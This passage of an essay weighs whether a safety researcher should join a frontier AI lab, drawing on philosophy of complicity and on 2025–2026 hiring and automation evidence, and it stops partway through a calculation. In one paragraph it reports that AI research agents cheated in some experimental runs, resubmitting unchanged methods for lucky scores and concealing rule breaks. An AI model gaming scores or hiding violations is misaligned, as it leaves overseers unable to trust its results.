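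Williams objected that this ignores George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and their deepest convictions. A person may come to see a commitment to a cause, a career or another person "as what his life is about". A utilitarian can count the satisfaction George gets from living by his convictions, but only as one satisfaction among many, to be given up whenever that would produce more satisfaction overall. What George should do then depends partly on what other people want. If the zealous chemist had gone into medicine, the same reasoning might have favored George refusing the job. Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to set aside a conviction he has built his life around because a stranger's ambitions have changed which choice produces the most satisfaction.

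As Williams pointed out, George takes his discomfort as a sign that the work is wrong. Someone who replies that George is merely squeamish, and is putting his own discomfort ahead of the people whom the weapons might kill, assumes that his feelings are only unpleasant experiences. Telling him that his discomfort is small compared with what is at stake doesn't show that he has misjudged the work.

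Williams's other example is harder. Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty of the inhabitants as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The prisoners are begging Jim to accept. Williams thought that Jim probably should, but that counting lives was not enough to establish this. If Jim refused, he would not have made Pedro shoot. Pedro would be carrying out his own intentions, and the captain would be lying if he claimed that Jim had left him no alternative.

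Williams did not fully explain why the two cases differ. He suggested asking how far an objection to killing people is simply an objection to their being killed, and whether it matters that the people at risk are present rather than hypothetical or in the future. On the second question, the researcher's case is closer to George's. Jim can save nineteen people standing in front of him, while she can only make a future catastrophe somewhat less likely. But the more confident she is that her own work would prevent the catastrophe, the more her case resembles Jim's.

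Williams also accepted that examples like George's arbitrarily limit the choices. George must take this job or remain unemployed, but a safety researcher with an offer from a frontier lab can often refuse it and do related safety work at a university, a non-profit or a government institute.

### MacAskill on harm

MacAskill considered two objections to taking a controversial job to donate the salary: that such jobs harm other people, and that they violate the worker's integrity. The first also applies to the familiar case of a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five, which most people think is wrong despite the net gain of four lives. MacAskill argued that many controversial jobs differ from the surgeon's case in one of two ways.

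Some jobs, including Sophie's at the petrochemical company, leave nobody worse off. MacAskill argued that the people climate change hurts most would all want her to take the job if they were well informed. He compared her with Jim, who kills someone Pedro would have killed anyway.

Safety researchers will find this condition hard to meet. Unless a researcher is completely replaceable, or slower than her substitute, some acceleration happens only because she joined the lab, and anyone it harms is worse off than if she had not joined.

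In other jobs, the worker foresees harm but doesn't intend it. MacAskill's example is a trader who speculates on wheat and donates her earnings. Her trades make prices more volatile, which hurts poor people. Another trader in her place would hurt different people, so some of her victims are worse off than they would have been. But she doesn't want to hurt them, and would gladly earn the same money harmlessly.

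MacAskill likens a trader who does less harm than her substitute to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, he likens her to a pilot who bombs an ammunition factory to end a war, knowing that some civilians will die. In that case, the good has to be much greater than the harm. We wouldn't think it right to cause the deaths of 100 civilians, even as a side effect, to save 101 others.

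This second defence suits a safety researcher better. She wants models that don't deceive people, and she would be just as happy if her method never brought the lab a customer. A capabilities engineer intends to make AI more capable, though she need not intend any disaster that follows. Both can therefore say that the harm is a side effect. The researcher can set her safety work against that harm, but the engineer may have only her donations, if she makes any. Unless they are completely replaceable, both have to show that the good they do far outweighs whatever harm depends on them.

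MacAskill thought anyone who still objected would have to explain why we admire Oskar Schindler, who made mess kits and later ammunition for the German army and spent the proceeds on saving 1,200 Jews. He thought Schindler would have been right to do this even if he could instead have escaped and saved far fewer.

But Schindler also deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another owner would have. A safety researcher following his example would have to do poor work on purpose whenever it helped the lab's products, and most researchers intend to do their jobs well. Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, draws a similar distinction. She thinks George should turn the job down, but finds it much easier to see why he might accept if he meant to sabotage the research and not merely to do it slowly. So Schindler's example is a better defence of people who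 join a harmful organisation to obstruct it than of those who join to help it do better work.

### Would joining violate her integrity?

For the sake of argument, MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse. He then describes two kinds of people who can take a controversial job without violating their integrity.

Some people can take a harmful job without violating their integrity because they have no commitment against the work. Many graduates feel no deep opposition to oil companies or banks, and many are young enough to be still deciding what they stand for. Someone who couldn't bear to work in oil could try finance. A capabilities engineer who has never worried much about AI probably betrays no conviction by taking the job either. The integrity objection does apply to a safety researcher who chose her field because she fears what the labs are building. It is therefore strongest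 against the people who worry most and barely applies to the indifferent, which suggests that violating one's integrity can't be the only thing wrong with doing harmful work.

Other people have a commitment that rests on a mistake. MacAskill imagines a climate campaigner who hates the idea of working for a petrochemical company because she cares about people and the environment, and employees of such companies usually harm both. If she could do more for the climate by taking the job and donating her salary, her reluctance is a mistake, and integrity requires her to revise it. His historical example is Friedrich Engels, who worked a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity than he would have by refusing.

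Whether our researcher is making the campaigner's mistake depends on what she is committed to. If she cares only about reducing the chance of a catastrophe, her objection to lab work is a prediction that it would raise that chance, and good evidence could show her she is wrong.

But we could say the same of George. He presumably opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, and taking the job would let him slow their development. By MacAskill's test, his reluctance looks like a mistake too, although MacAskill began by granting that George was right to feel it. We can avoid the contradiction only if George is committed to not making such weapons himself, as well as to there being fewer of them. Some people who worry about AI have a commitment of this kind. They believe that nobody, themselves included, should build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. No fact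 about who would take the job instead could show that this belief is mistaken.

A researcher can find out which kind of commitment she has by imagining that she knew for certain that joining a lab would make a catastrophe less likely. If her reluctance would disappear, it rests on a prediction, and she should look at the evidence on hiring and spillover. If it would remain, she is in George's position, and Engels's example doesn't help her much. Engels kept the books of one firm among thousands and gave the money to its enemies, whereas she would be improving the technology she objects to, at one of the few companies able to build it.

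### What makes someone complicit

Complicity, unlike integrity, concerns a person's relationship to other people's wrongdoing rather than to her own convictions. It is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others chiefly commit, so it arises only if the lab is doing something wrong. Somebody who thinks a careful company is entitled to build frontier models will see nothing to be complicit in, but many safety researchers think the labs have no right to take the risks they are taking with other people's lives.

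The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who take part in a collective wrong are responsible for it even if they made no difference. According to the blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, he was rejecting two common assumptions. The first is that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and the second is that they are accountable only if they could control whether it happened. The replaceability argument relies on the first.

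*Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz, 2023) explains Kutz's view that people act jointly when they have roughly the same goal and each voluntarily does something meant to contribute to it. Each then shares responsibility for the result. Kutz's example is the crews who bombed Dresden in the Second World War. The city would still have burned if any one of them had not taken part, but they are all responsible for the deaths. This includes an airman who opposed the raid and flew only because he feared a dishonourable discharge.

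According to Donohue, Kutz applied this to George's laboratory and held that everyone who works there voluntarily, and could find out what it makes, is accountable to the victims of its weapons. It doesn't matter that another chemist would have taken George's place, because that chemist would then have been accountable instead.

On this account, a capabilities engineer at a frontier lab is plainly a participant. So is a safety researcher whose method is a stage in training each new model. Like the reluctant airman, she does her part in a project she wishes nobody had started. Her position is less clear if she only tests finished models for dangerous abilities, or works on theory that the product teams never use. Kutz separately discusses what he calls facilitation, where a person helps others do wrong without intentionally promoting it. Facilitation may better describe the role of a researcher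 whose main effect is to reassure investors.

Kutz's remark about employees would also implicate the lab's cooks and receptionists. Katz notes that Kutz lets some employees bear more responsibility than others, but Donohue thinks the account still fails to distinguish those who are to blame from those who aren't. She imagines a company where sexual harassment is common but is not part of the company's goals. Kutz's account seems to implicate either nobody or the entire staff, when we would naturally blame the employees who laugh along and not those who report the harassment.

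Other critics want to keep causation as a condition of responsibility. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) argues that when we hold someone to account for an event, we assume her actions and intentions help explain why it occurred. Without that assumption, it is hard to see the point of holding her responsible.

### Contributing without making a difference

The legal philosopher John Gardner also thought that complicity requires causation, but he denied that this helps people who say they are replaceable. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argues that an accomplice contributes to a wrong through the person who commits it. Suppose I lend a burglar tools, and she uses them to break into a house she could have entered without them. I am complicit because my tools actually helped. If they hadn't helped at all, I would have tried to assist her and failed, which may be wrong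 but isn't complicity.

A replaceable researcher's contribution is in some ways easier to identify than that of a bomber crew at Dresden. All the crews dropped their bombs, so it is hard to say whose mattered. When a lab hires one of two candidates, only the one hired does the work, and her code ends up in the model. She clearly contributed, even if the lab would otherwise have had similar code from someone else.

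Gardner discussed the arms dealer who says, "If I don't do it, somebody else will". He accepted that the dealer might be right that the same total number of weapons would be sold without him. But Gardner thought the dealer could not treat the competitor's sales he prevented as cancelling his own. The dealer has to answer for his own sales in a way that he doesn't have to answer for his competitor's. He could justify them by pointing to the sales he prevented only if he went into the business to prevent them, which most dealers who use this defence did not.

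Gardner was inclined to think that we should care as much about other people's wrongs as about our own, and that failing to prevent a wrong can sometimes make us accomplices to it. So George isn't automatically blameless if he refuses. But Gardner added that we can usually control our own conduct better than anyone else's. A researcher who declines a lab's offer will rarely be able to stop the next candidate from doing harm.

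Suppose again that our researcher brings more capable AI forward by five days, and that her substitute would have brought it forward by four. On Gardner's account, she contributed to all five days, and she can't offset her substitute's four unless she joined in order to prevent them. That might be true of someone who took the job to keep out a reckless rival, but most safety researchers join because they want to do safety work. That work may justify what they do, but it then has to be worth five days of acceleration rather than one.

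Gardner's requirement seems too strict in one respect. Two researchers might do the same work and know the same facts about their substitutes, but join for different reasons. One joins mainly to displace her rival. The other joins to study deception, having noted that she would add only one day to the acceleration her rival would have caused. It is odd that the second should have to justify four more days than the first. The requirement is more convincing against people who never considered the alternative until someone criticised them. A capabilities engineer who took the job for the salary, and later hears that there were 500 other applicants, can't claim that they were her reason for taking it.

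Gardner's account also treats some safety researchers more leniently than Kutz's does. If the lab never uses a researcher's technique, she hasn't contributed through it, though she may still have contributed through her reputation.

### Degrees of complicity

Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree, which gives replaceability a limited role. In Katz's summary of their minimum conditions, a person must voluntarily do something that contributes to someone else's wrong, and must know, or be in a position to know, both that it is wrong and that she is contributing. It is enough that her act could have been necessary to the wrong, even if it turned out not to be.

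Lepora and Goodin measure how essential a contribution is by its "centrality". This is the share of the possible ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which the person's act is necessary. Suppose a lab could release a dangerous model on schedule in ten equally likely ways, and needs our researcher's method in two of them. The centrality of her contribution is 0.2. Centrality falls as she becomes more replaceable, that is, as the method becomes easier to get elsewhere.

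Centrality is only one part of the assessment. The summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives a formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S).

R is the person's responsibility, which depends on how freely she acted and how much she knew. B is how bad the wrong is. C is her contribution, which combines centrality with other factors, such as how close her act was to the wrong and whether anyone could reverse it. S is how much she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The table uses invented numbers to apply the formula to four people at the same lab.

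| | R | B | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher, easy to replace | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety researcher, hard to replace | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| Capabilities engineer, easy to replace | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| Capabilities engineer, hard to replace | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 3 | 7 |

Being easy to replace reduces the blame by three points in both jobs. But the engineer who wants the lab to succeed keeps another three points of blame, however many people applied for her job. Under the formula, a very good safety researcher also gets as much blame as an ordinary engineer, because the lab would struggle to replace her. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the numbers only illustrate how the parts of the formula combine. But the formula multiplies a person's contribution by how bad the outcome is, so someone who thinks the lab might cause human extinction can't dismiss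 her part in it just because it is small.

Someone forced to help, like a bank teller with a gun to her head, has an R of zero and deserves no blame. George might claim a little of this excuse because his family needs the money, but a researcher choosing between several good offers can't.

### Justification, excuse and less blame

People who say "someone else would have done it" may mean that they did nothing wrong, that they did wrong but weren't at fault, or that they were at fault but deserve less blame. Philosophers call the first defence a justification and the second an excuse.

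Replaceability alone can't justify taking a harmful job. It reduces the harm that depends on whether a particular person takes the job, but that person still needs a reason to take it. The reason MacAskill gives is always donations, and without them Sophie would have little reason to take her petrochemical job except the pay.

Being replaceable is hardly an excuse. Excuses usually appeal to something like ignorance or fear, and the fact that others would take the job doesn't frighten a researcher into accepting it or stop her from knowing what the lab does. A mistaken belief that she is replaceable might excuse her, if she had good grounds for it. Someone who took a job before 2015 because of 80,000 Hours' early posts could say that she reasonably believed her effect would be close to zero. Someone taking a job today would find that harder to say, now that the organisation rejects the argument.

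Replaceability works better as a reason to blame a researcher less, at least on Lepora and Goodin's account. But this mostly helps people judging her afterwards. It doesn't tell her whether she should accept a job offer. The argument often persuades because the people making it slide from the claim that she deserves less blame to the claim that she did nothing wrong.

### When the good outweighs the complicity

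Katz reports that Lepora and Goodin regard complicity as wrong in one respect, which other considerations can outweigh. An accomplice has "a moral case to answer", and sometimes she can answer it. But *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (Mellema 2016) argues that contributing to another person's wrong as an accomplice is always blameworthy. We would then have to blame Schindler for the ammunition or deny that he was an accomplice, and neither seems right.

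A safety researcher can therefore admit that she would be complicit and still be right to join. If her work had a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe, it would be strange to give it up over five days of acceleration. This defence is more demanding than replaceability, since it depends on her work having that chance, but it is better because it works even if nobody else could have done her job.

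A safety researcher considering a job at an AI lab has to ask whether she could do the same good with less complicity. Suppose she could do nearly as valuable research at a government institute. Then she can't justify joining the lab by the whole value of her research, since most of that value doesn't depend on her being there. She has to show that the value added by the lab's better models and greater computing power outweighs the help she would give the lab.

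Her contribution isn't confined to the good part of the company just because her work is called "safety". Katz imagines an agency funding a government's excellent arts programme, knowing that the government is carrying out ethnic cleansing. He thinks the agency is complicit, perhaps because its gift makes the government as a whole look more legitimate, and that helping struggling artists doesn't do enough good to justify the funding. A respected safety researcher lends a lab legitimacy in the same way, though preventing a catastrophe would be a much greater good than helping artists.

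She can reduce this effect by speaking openly, which is a duty on Donohue's account of complicity. Donohue thinks we owe other people sincerity about what they should do. If a student tells her roommate that she plans to cheat in an exam, and the roommate just nods, the roommate is complicit in the cheating, even if objecting would not have prevented it. Actions can also express approval. A getaway driver behaves as though the robbery were permissible, whatever he privately thinks. By this standard, a researcher who believes her lab is acting wrongly but never tells her colleagues is complicit, however good her research is. She would also have a strong reason not to sign an agreement that stopped her from criticising the company.

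She can also lose her original justification if the lab moves her from studying deception to preparing a product launch, and she then has to decide again whether to stay. By then she may be a worse judge of that question. MacAskill worried that people in lucrative careers would gradually adopt their colleagues' values, and suggested that they announce their intentions so publicly that abandoning them would be embarrassing. Before her first day, a safety researcher could similarly tell friends outside the lab what would make her resign, and ask them to remind her.

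## How easily frontier labs replace a researcher

However a safety researcher views her responsibility, the amount of acceleration that depends on her is determined by whom the lab would find to replace her. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is hard to interpret. Companies have offered a few researchers fortunes, as if nobody else could do their work, while junior engineers have found it harder to get hired. AI systems have also taken over some of the research, so the lab might replace her with AI instead of another person.

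### What high pay can show

In June 2025 Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that Meta had made such offers only for a few leadership posts. That summer the New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million over four years.

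Rising pay does not prove that the supply of researchers is inelastic, because pay also rises when employers want more people. If supply were inelastic, nearly all of a newcomer's labour would be additional. Suppose 1,000 people do frontier research and a surge of investment raises their pay by 50 per cent. If the higher pay attracts 50 more people, the elasticity of supply is roughly 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1. If it attracts another 1,000, the elasticity is roughly 100 ÷ 50 = 2. With a demand elasticity of 1, the net hiring effect is 0.91 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. To tell which case is closer to reality, we would need to know how many people entered the field and how many of them were already on their way before pay went up.

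The largest offers are even less useful for this purpose, because they went mostly to people who already worked in AI. When one company outbids another for a researcher, the field employs the same number of people as before. Such an offer is better evidence of how much the buyer thinks it would lose by hiring the next candidate instead, or by leaving this one with a rival. Meta evidently thought this loss would be large for a few leaders in capabilities research, but that is little evidence about an ordinary member of a safety team.

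Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that many of his staff had turned down Meta and that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals. So the supply of these researchers to Meta wasn't very responsive to pay, but supply to one company is weak evidence about supply to the whole field.

### Vacancies and applicants

Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Fortune (2025) counted 200 job postings there in May 2025, and *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, a July 2026 entry in an OECD incident monitor, reported that the company was recruiting 32 safety and security specialists. Todd's description of AI safety in 2020 as a case of threshold hiring therefore still seems to fit, and a safety researcher who joins Anthropic probably displaces nobody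 at first.

Anthropic also recruits from a wide pool. Its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, tells applicants that about half its technical staff had no previous machine-learning experience. *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruiting post for its safeguards team, asked for a strong machine-learning background but not for safety experience. Many engineers at other companies also want to move to AI labs. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, reports that engineers who leave Google, Apple and Meta go mostly to AI labs, and describes a job market that is strong for some people but difficult for most.

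A lab can probably fill almost any engineering post, but it may still lose some work when a particular candidate declines. Suppose she would have stayed for three years, and the post stays empty for three months. Even if her replacement is just as good, the lab loses one twelfth of the work, or about 8 per cent. If the search takes six months, it loses about 17 per cent. Labs rarely publish how long their posts stay open.

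People often cite the number of applicants per place at safety fellowships and lab residencies as proof that newcomers are replaceable. Programmes report this ratio inconsistently, and it can mislead even when it is accurate. If the same 2,000 people apply to four fellowships with 50 places each, every programme can truthfully report 40 applicants per place, but there are only ten per place across all four. If the selectors think 240 of those people could do good research, there are only 1.2 such applicants per place, and a strong candidate who drops out is hard to replace. The programmes would still fill every place, but the last fellow chosen might be much weaker.

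### Fewer junior posts

The best data on who gets hired come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the company's internal records and 17 interviews with employees. Two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic. According to NDTV, the paper found that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 9 per cent by 2026, while the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent.

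Anthropic may not be hiring fewer juniors, even though they make up a smaller share of its technical hires. If 27 of every 100 technical hires used to be junior, Anthropic would have to make 300 technical hires at the new rate to hire 27 juniors. Technical hiring did grow, so the number of junior hires fell only if technical hiring less than tripled.

Wilmers and colleagues link the change to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software. By April 2026, engineering and research teams had made junior technical hiring a lower priority. In a survey that month, roughly one in three managers in machine learning said that AI had led them to cut back on hiring, as did one in five in software engineering. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said this was because experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does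 much of this work, so "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The interview is quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

We should treat this explanation with some caution. Most of the managers surveyed did not report hiring less because of AI, and a company that has become rich and famous can attract experienced people it couldn't have hired two years earlier. Anthropic also sells the agents it says caused the change. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the company's motives for publishing, shortly before it was expected to list its shares. But the figures for junior hiring don't depend on the explanation. If a similar number of beginners now compete for a smaller share of the posts, each one hired is more likely to be taking a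 post that another would have filled.

### After a leader leaves

Resignations are a rough natural experiment, because we can see what happened to the work afterwards. The best-documented case is the break-up of OpenAI's superalignment team, whose quarrel with the company over computing power was discussed earlier. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike had led the team since 2023. Its goal was to build an AI system that could do alignment research, research on making AI act as people intend.

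OpenAI named Jakub Pachocki chief scientist the same day Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024. Leike left that week. OpenAI dissolved the team, moved its members to other groups and put John Schulman in charge of alignment. Schulman left for Anthropic less than three months later. OpenAI continued its safety research, and in December it published a method for training models to reason about safety rules before they answer.

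Leike also joined Anthropic, where he led a team with much the same goal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports tests of AI agents that do alignment research, and cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 plan to automate such research. Kirchner had also moved from the OpenAI team to Anthropic. OpenAI filled the posts almost at once, so counting them would not have shown that part of the research programme had moved to Anthropic with the people who cared about it.

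Still, we can't tell how much difference the resignations themselves made. The leaders left partly because they thought OpenAI was neglecting their work, so that work might have shrunk even if they had stayed. We also don't know how quickly Anthropic would have taken up the same research without Leike.

An engineer's departure from a lab may leave the field with one fewer worker, but a famous research leader may go on to start a company that hires others, as Sutskever did. In June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within three months and began hiring.

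Most resignations are less informative. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes the departure as adding to public anxiety about AI. That may be its main effect, but we can't infer from it how quickly somebody else took over his projects.

### When Anthropic moved 150 engineers

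In the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided that the risk of attacks on its systems was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how, starting in early April, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from reinforcement learning or pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

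This gives some idea of what a lab does when it suddenly needs more safety and security staff. The lab reassigned 150 people it already had instead of recruiting specialists, and most of them apparently learned the new work fast enough to finish in a few months. If they spent an average of three months on it, that came to about 37 person-years of work.

As a result, product teams stopped developing most new features, although thousands of engineers outside the company would presumably have liked the jobs. So over a few months, outside applicants could not replace engineers who already knew the company's systems.

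For a safety researcher, this changes the comparison between joining and declining. Suppose Anthropic needs one more person to secure its training systems, and she turns the job down. If the company moves an engineer from a product team to fill it, the security work gets done but the product is delayed. If she accepts, the engineer stays on the product. Her joining therefore speeds up the product, even though the company could easily have filled the security job without her. The chain of replacement that Todd described can run entirely inside one company, and a researcher who considers only the job she was offered will miss its effect on other teams.

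We can't estimate from this episode how large the effect usually is. Anthropic moved many people at once in what it treated as an emergency. Had it needed to cover only one person's work, it might have spread that work among her colleagues. It chose to delay its products, so we can't infer that it couldn't have kept them on schedule. The 150 were product engineers, and security engineering may be easier to learn than research on deception. Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month that spring, so even if we had monthly measurements of its models, it would be hard to separate the effects of the freeze from those of moving the engineers.

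### How much research Claude leads

A lab short of people can also give the work to an AI system. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its research and development its model, Claude, carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which the research group Epoch AI devised and which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

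In August, Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and nothing it measured had reached AL5.

These are the company's own figures, and Claude helped to produce them. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model gave it a level. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the result. Claude leading 26 per cent of internal AI research and development also doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without 26 per cent of its researchers, because somebody still supervises that work, and an employee who hands over a quarter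 of her tasks may just do more of the others.

In November, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated for 11 weeks and found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the speed-up by October 2026 to AI, working mainly as a research assistant with people still in control. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, METR disclosed, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

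Anthropic's staff think the gain is much larger. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had warned in May 2026 that an earlier survey of the company's staff was weak evidence, partly because it was small and people are bad at estimating such gains. Even if AI makes some tasks 12 times as fast, overall progress may speed up much less. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and now takes a twelfth as long, while everything else takes as long as before. She then finishes a project in 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 = 0.54 of the old time, so she is only about 1.8 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled this kind of limit in more detail, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with him.

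### Agents beside 28 researchers

The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing whether an agent could do a safety researcher's job. It covered ten ways models misbehave, including deception, which our researcher was offered a job studying.

For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. It then got a score and tried again, and could build on the other agents' findings. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour the method had closed on several tests. A separate check excluded methods that made the model noticeably worse at other things.

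The 28 human participants averaged two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented faithfully. The participants' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The agents' win is less clear than it sounds, because the humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' winning method for each problem was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck in the scoring probably helped it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on other abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison.

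Cost may matter more to an employer than who won. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a human researcher cost $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips they used for training, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. At those prices, a lab has little reason to leave this kind of work undone when a candidate turns down the job.

The agents could work this way only because people had already built tests for the problems. Chen and colleagues expect humans to choose or build the tests and to refine the methods agents find. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others concealed that they had broken a rule. The experiment gives no reason to think agents could replace researchers on problems that have no reliable test, such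 as finding out whether a very capable model is hiding its aims.

### Whether agents make a new hire matter less or more

If AI agents can do the same work as a researcher, hiring her adds little. Suppose a lab wants to test 20 variants of a method this month. Without her, it can still test all 20 by running a few more agents. Hiring her may add an employee, but her replaceability *r* for that task is close to 1. Agents can therefore allow the number of people in the field to grow without a matching increase in the amount of work done, whereas earlier examples treated the two together.

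But agents still need people to direct them. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026 agents working interactively with employees put in six hours for every hour the employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* similarly describes human review of code as Anthropic's new constraint. If a lab has too few supervisors to make full use of its agents, another supervisor adds her own work and some additional work from the agents.

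Suppose a researcher with six agents produces as much as three people did before. If she turns down the job and her colleagues have no attention to spare, the lab loses the output of three people. If her colleagues can each take on one more agent without their own work getting worse, the lab loses very little. We can't tell from the ratio of six agents to one researcher which case is closer to the truth.

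Agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, but this is ambiguous evidence that attention is scarce. It could mean that valuable work stands idle because people are too busy, or that people leave sessions open while they eat lunch, since a waiting agent costs almost nothing. There is better evidence in the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising agents, which rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, so the shortage of attention probably slows Anthropic's work without halting it.

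Both effects are real, and which one is larger depends on the job. A junior engineer who mostly carries out other people's designs competes directly with agents. An experienced researcher who can tell when a promising result is spurious can get more out of them. This fits Wilmers and colleagues' finding that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise. But Chen and colleagues found that human guidance added nothing on problems with good tests, so the researcher's judgement probably matters most where such tests don't exist. She could also use that judgement to direct agents on capabilities work. Whether more capabilities labour brings powerful AI forward also depends on how much computing power the lab has.

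### Estimates for three kinds of hire

Nobody has measured the net hiring effect at frontier labs. The ranges below are inferences from the evidence in this section, and reasonable people could choose different ones. They are for the number of people employed at frontier labs over the first two or three years, assuming the researcher would otherwise work outside those labs.

| Hire | Inferred net hiring effect |
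|---|---|
| Junior engineer | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Experienced safety researcher | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Research leader | 0.7 to 1 |

For the junior engineer, the formula gives 0.1 if supply is nine times as elastic as demand and 0.4 if it is one and a half times as elastic. Supply is probably more elastic, because many engineers want these jobs and can work elsewhere. Demand is harder to judge. A cheap alternative to a worker often makes employers more sensitive to her pay, which would raise the net hiring effect. But when an agent costs $4 an hour, few managers will hire a beginner instead because her salary is slightly lower. The estimate is above zero because labs are still growing and some teams would take one more good applicant, though agents might have done much of her work anyway.

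An experienced safety researcher has fewer competitors. Under threshold hiring, her effect is close to one at first and falls later. The lower end of her range allows for labs that hire capable people without safety experience or move engineers from product teams. Her range is in the upper part of Todd's 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary jobs, which seems about right for someone with rare skills in a growing field.

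The formula for a market of similar workers doesn't work well for a research leader. A lab will usually fill her post, but often by promoting someone whose old job must then be filled, so the field probably ends up close to one person short. Counting her as one person also understates her contribution, because she chooses the problems that other people and many agents work on. The assumption behind the table also fails if her alternative is to found a company, as Sutskever did. Joining an existing lab instead might even reduce the number of people working on frontier AI.

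## The net effect of one hire

The net hiring effect is a number of people, but a researcher who worries about acceleration wants to know how much sooner AI would arrive because of her. To estimate that from the net hiring effect, we have to guess how research progress depends on the number of researchers and how much of her safety work feeds into capabilities. For an ordinary hire, the estimated acceleration is minutes per year.

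### Turning a hire into minutes

Suppose 10,000 people do frontier AI research, and that the speed of progress is proportional to their number raised to the power 0.4. With an output exponent of 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. With 0.4, they make only 2^0.4 = 1.32 times as much. One extra person enlarges the field by 0.01 per cent and speeds it up by about 0.004 per cent. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so an average researcher who displaces nobody brings more capable AI forward by

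526,000 × 0.4 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 21 minutes for each year she works.

A safety researcher adds less. Suppose the net hiring effect is 0.5 and her spillover share is 0.3, meaning that her work does 30 per cent as much for capabilities as an average capabilities researcher's. Then she adds

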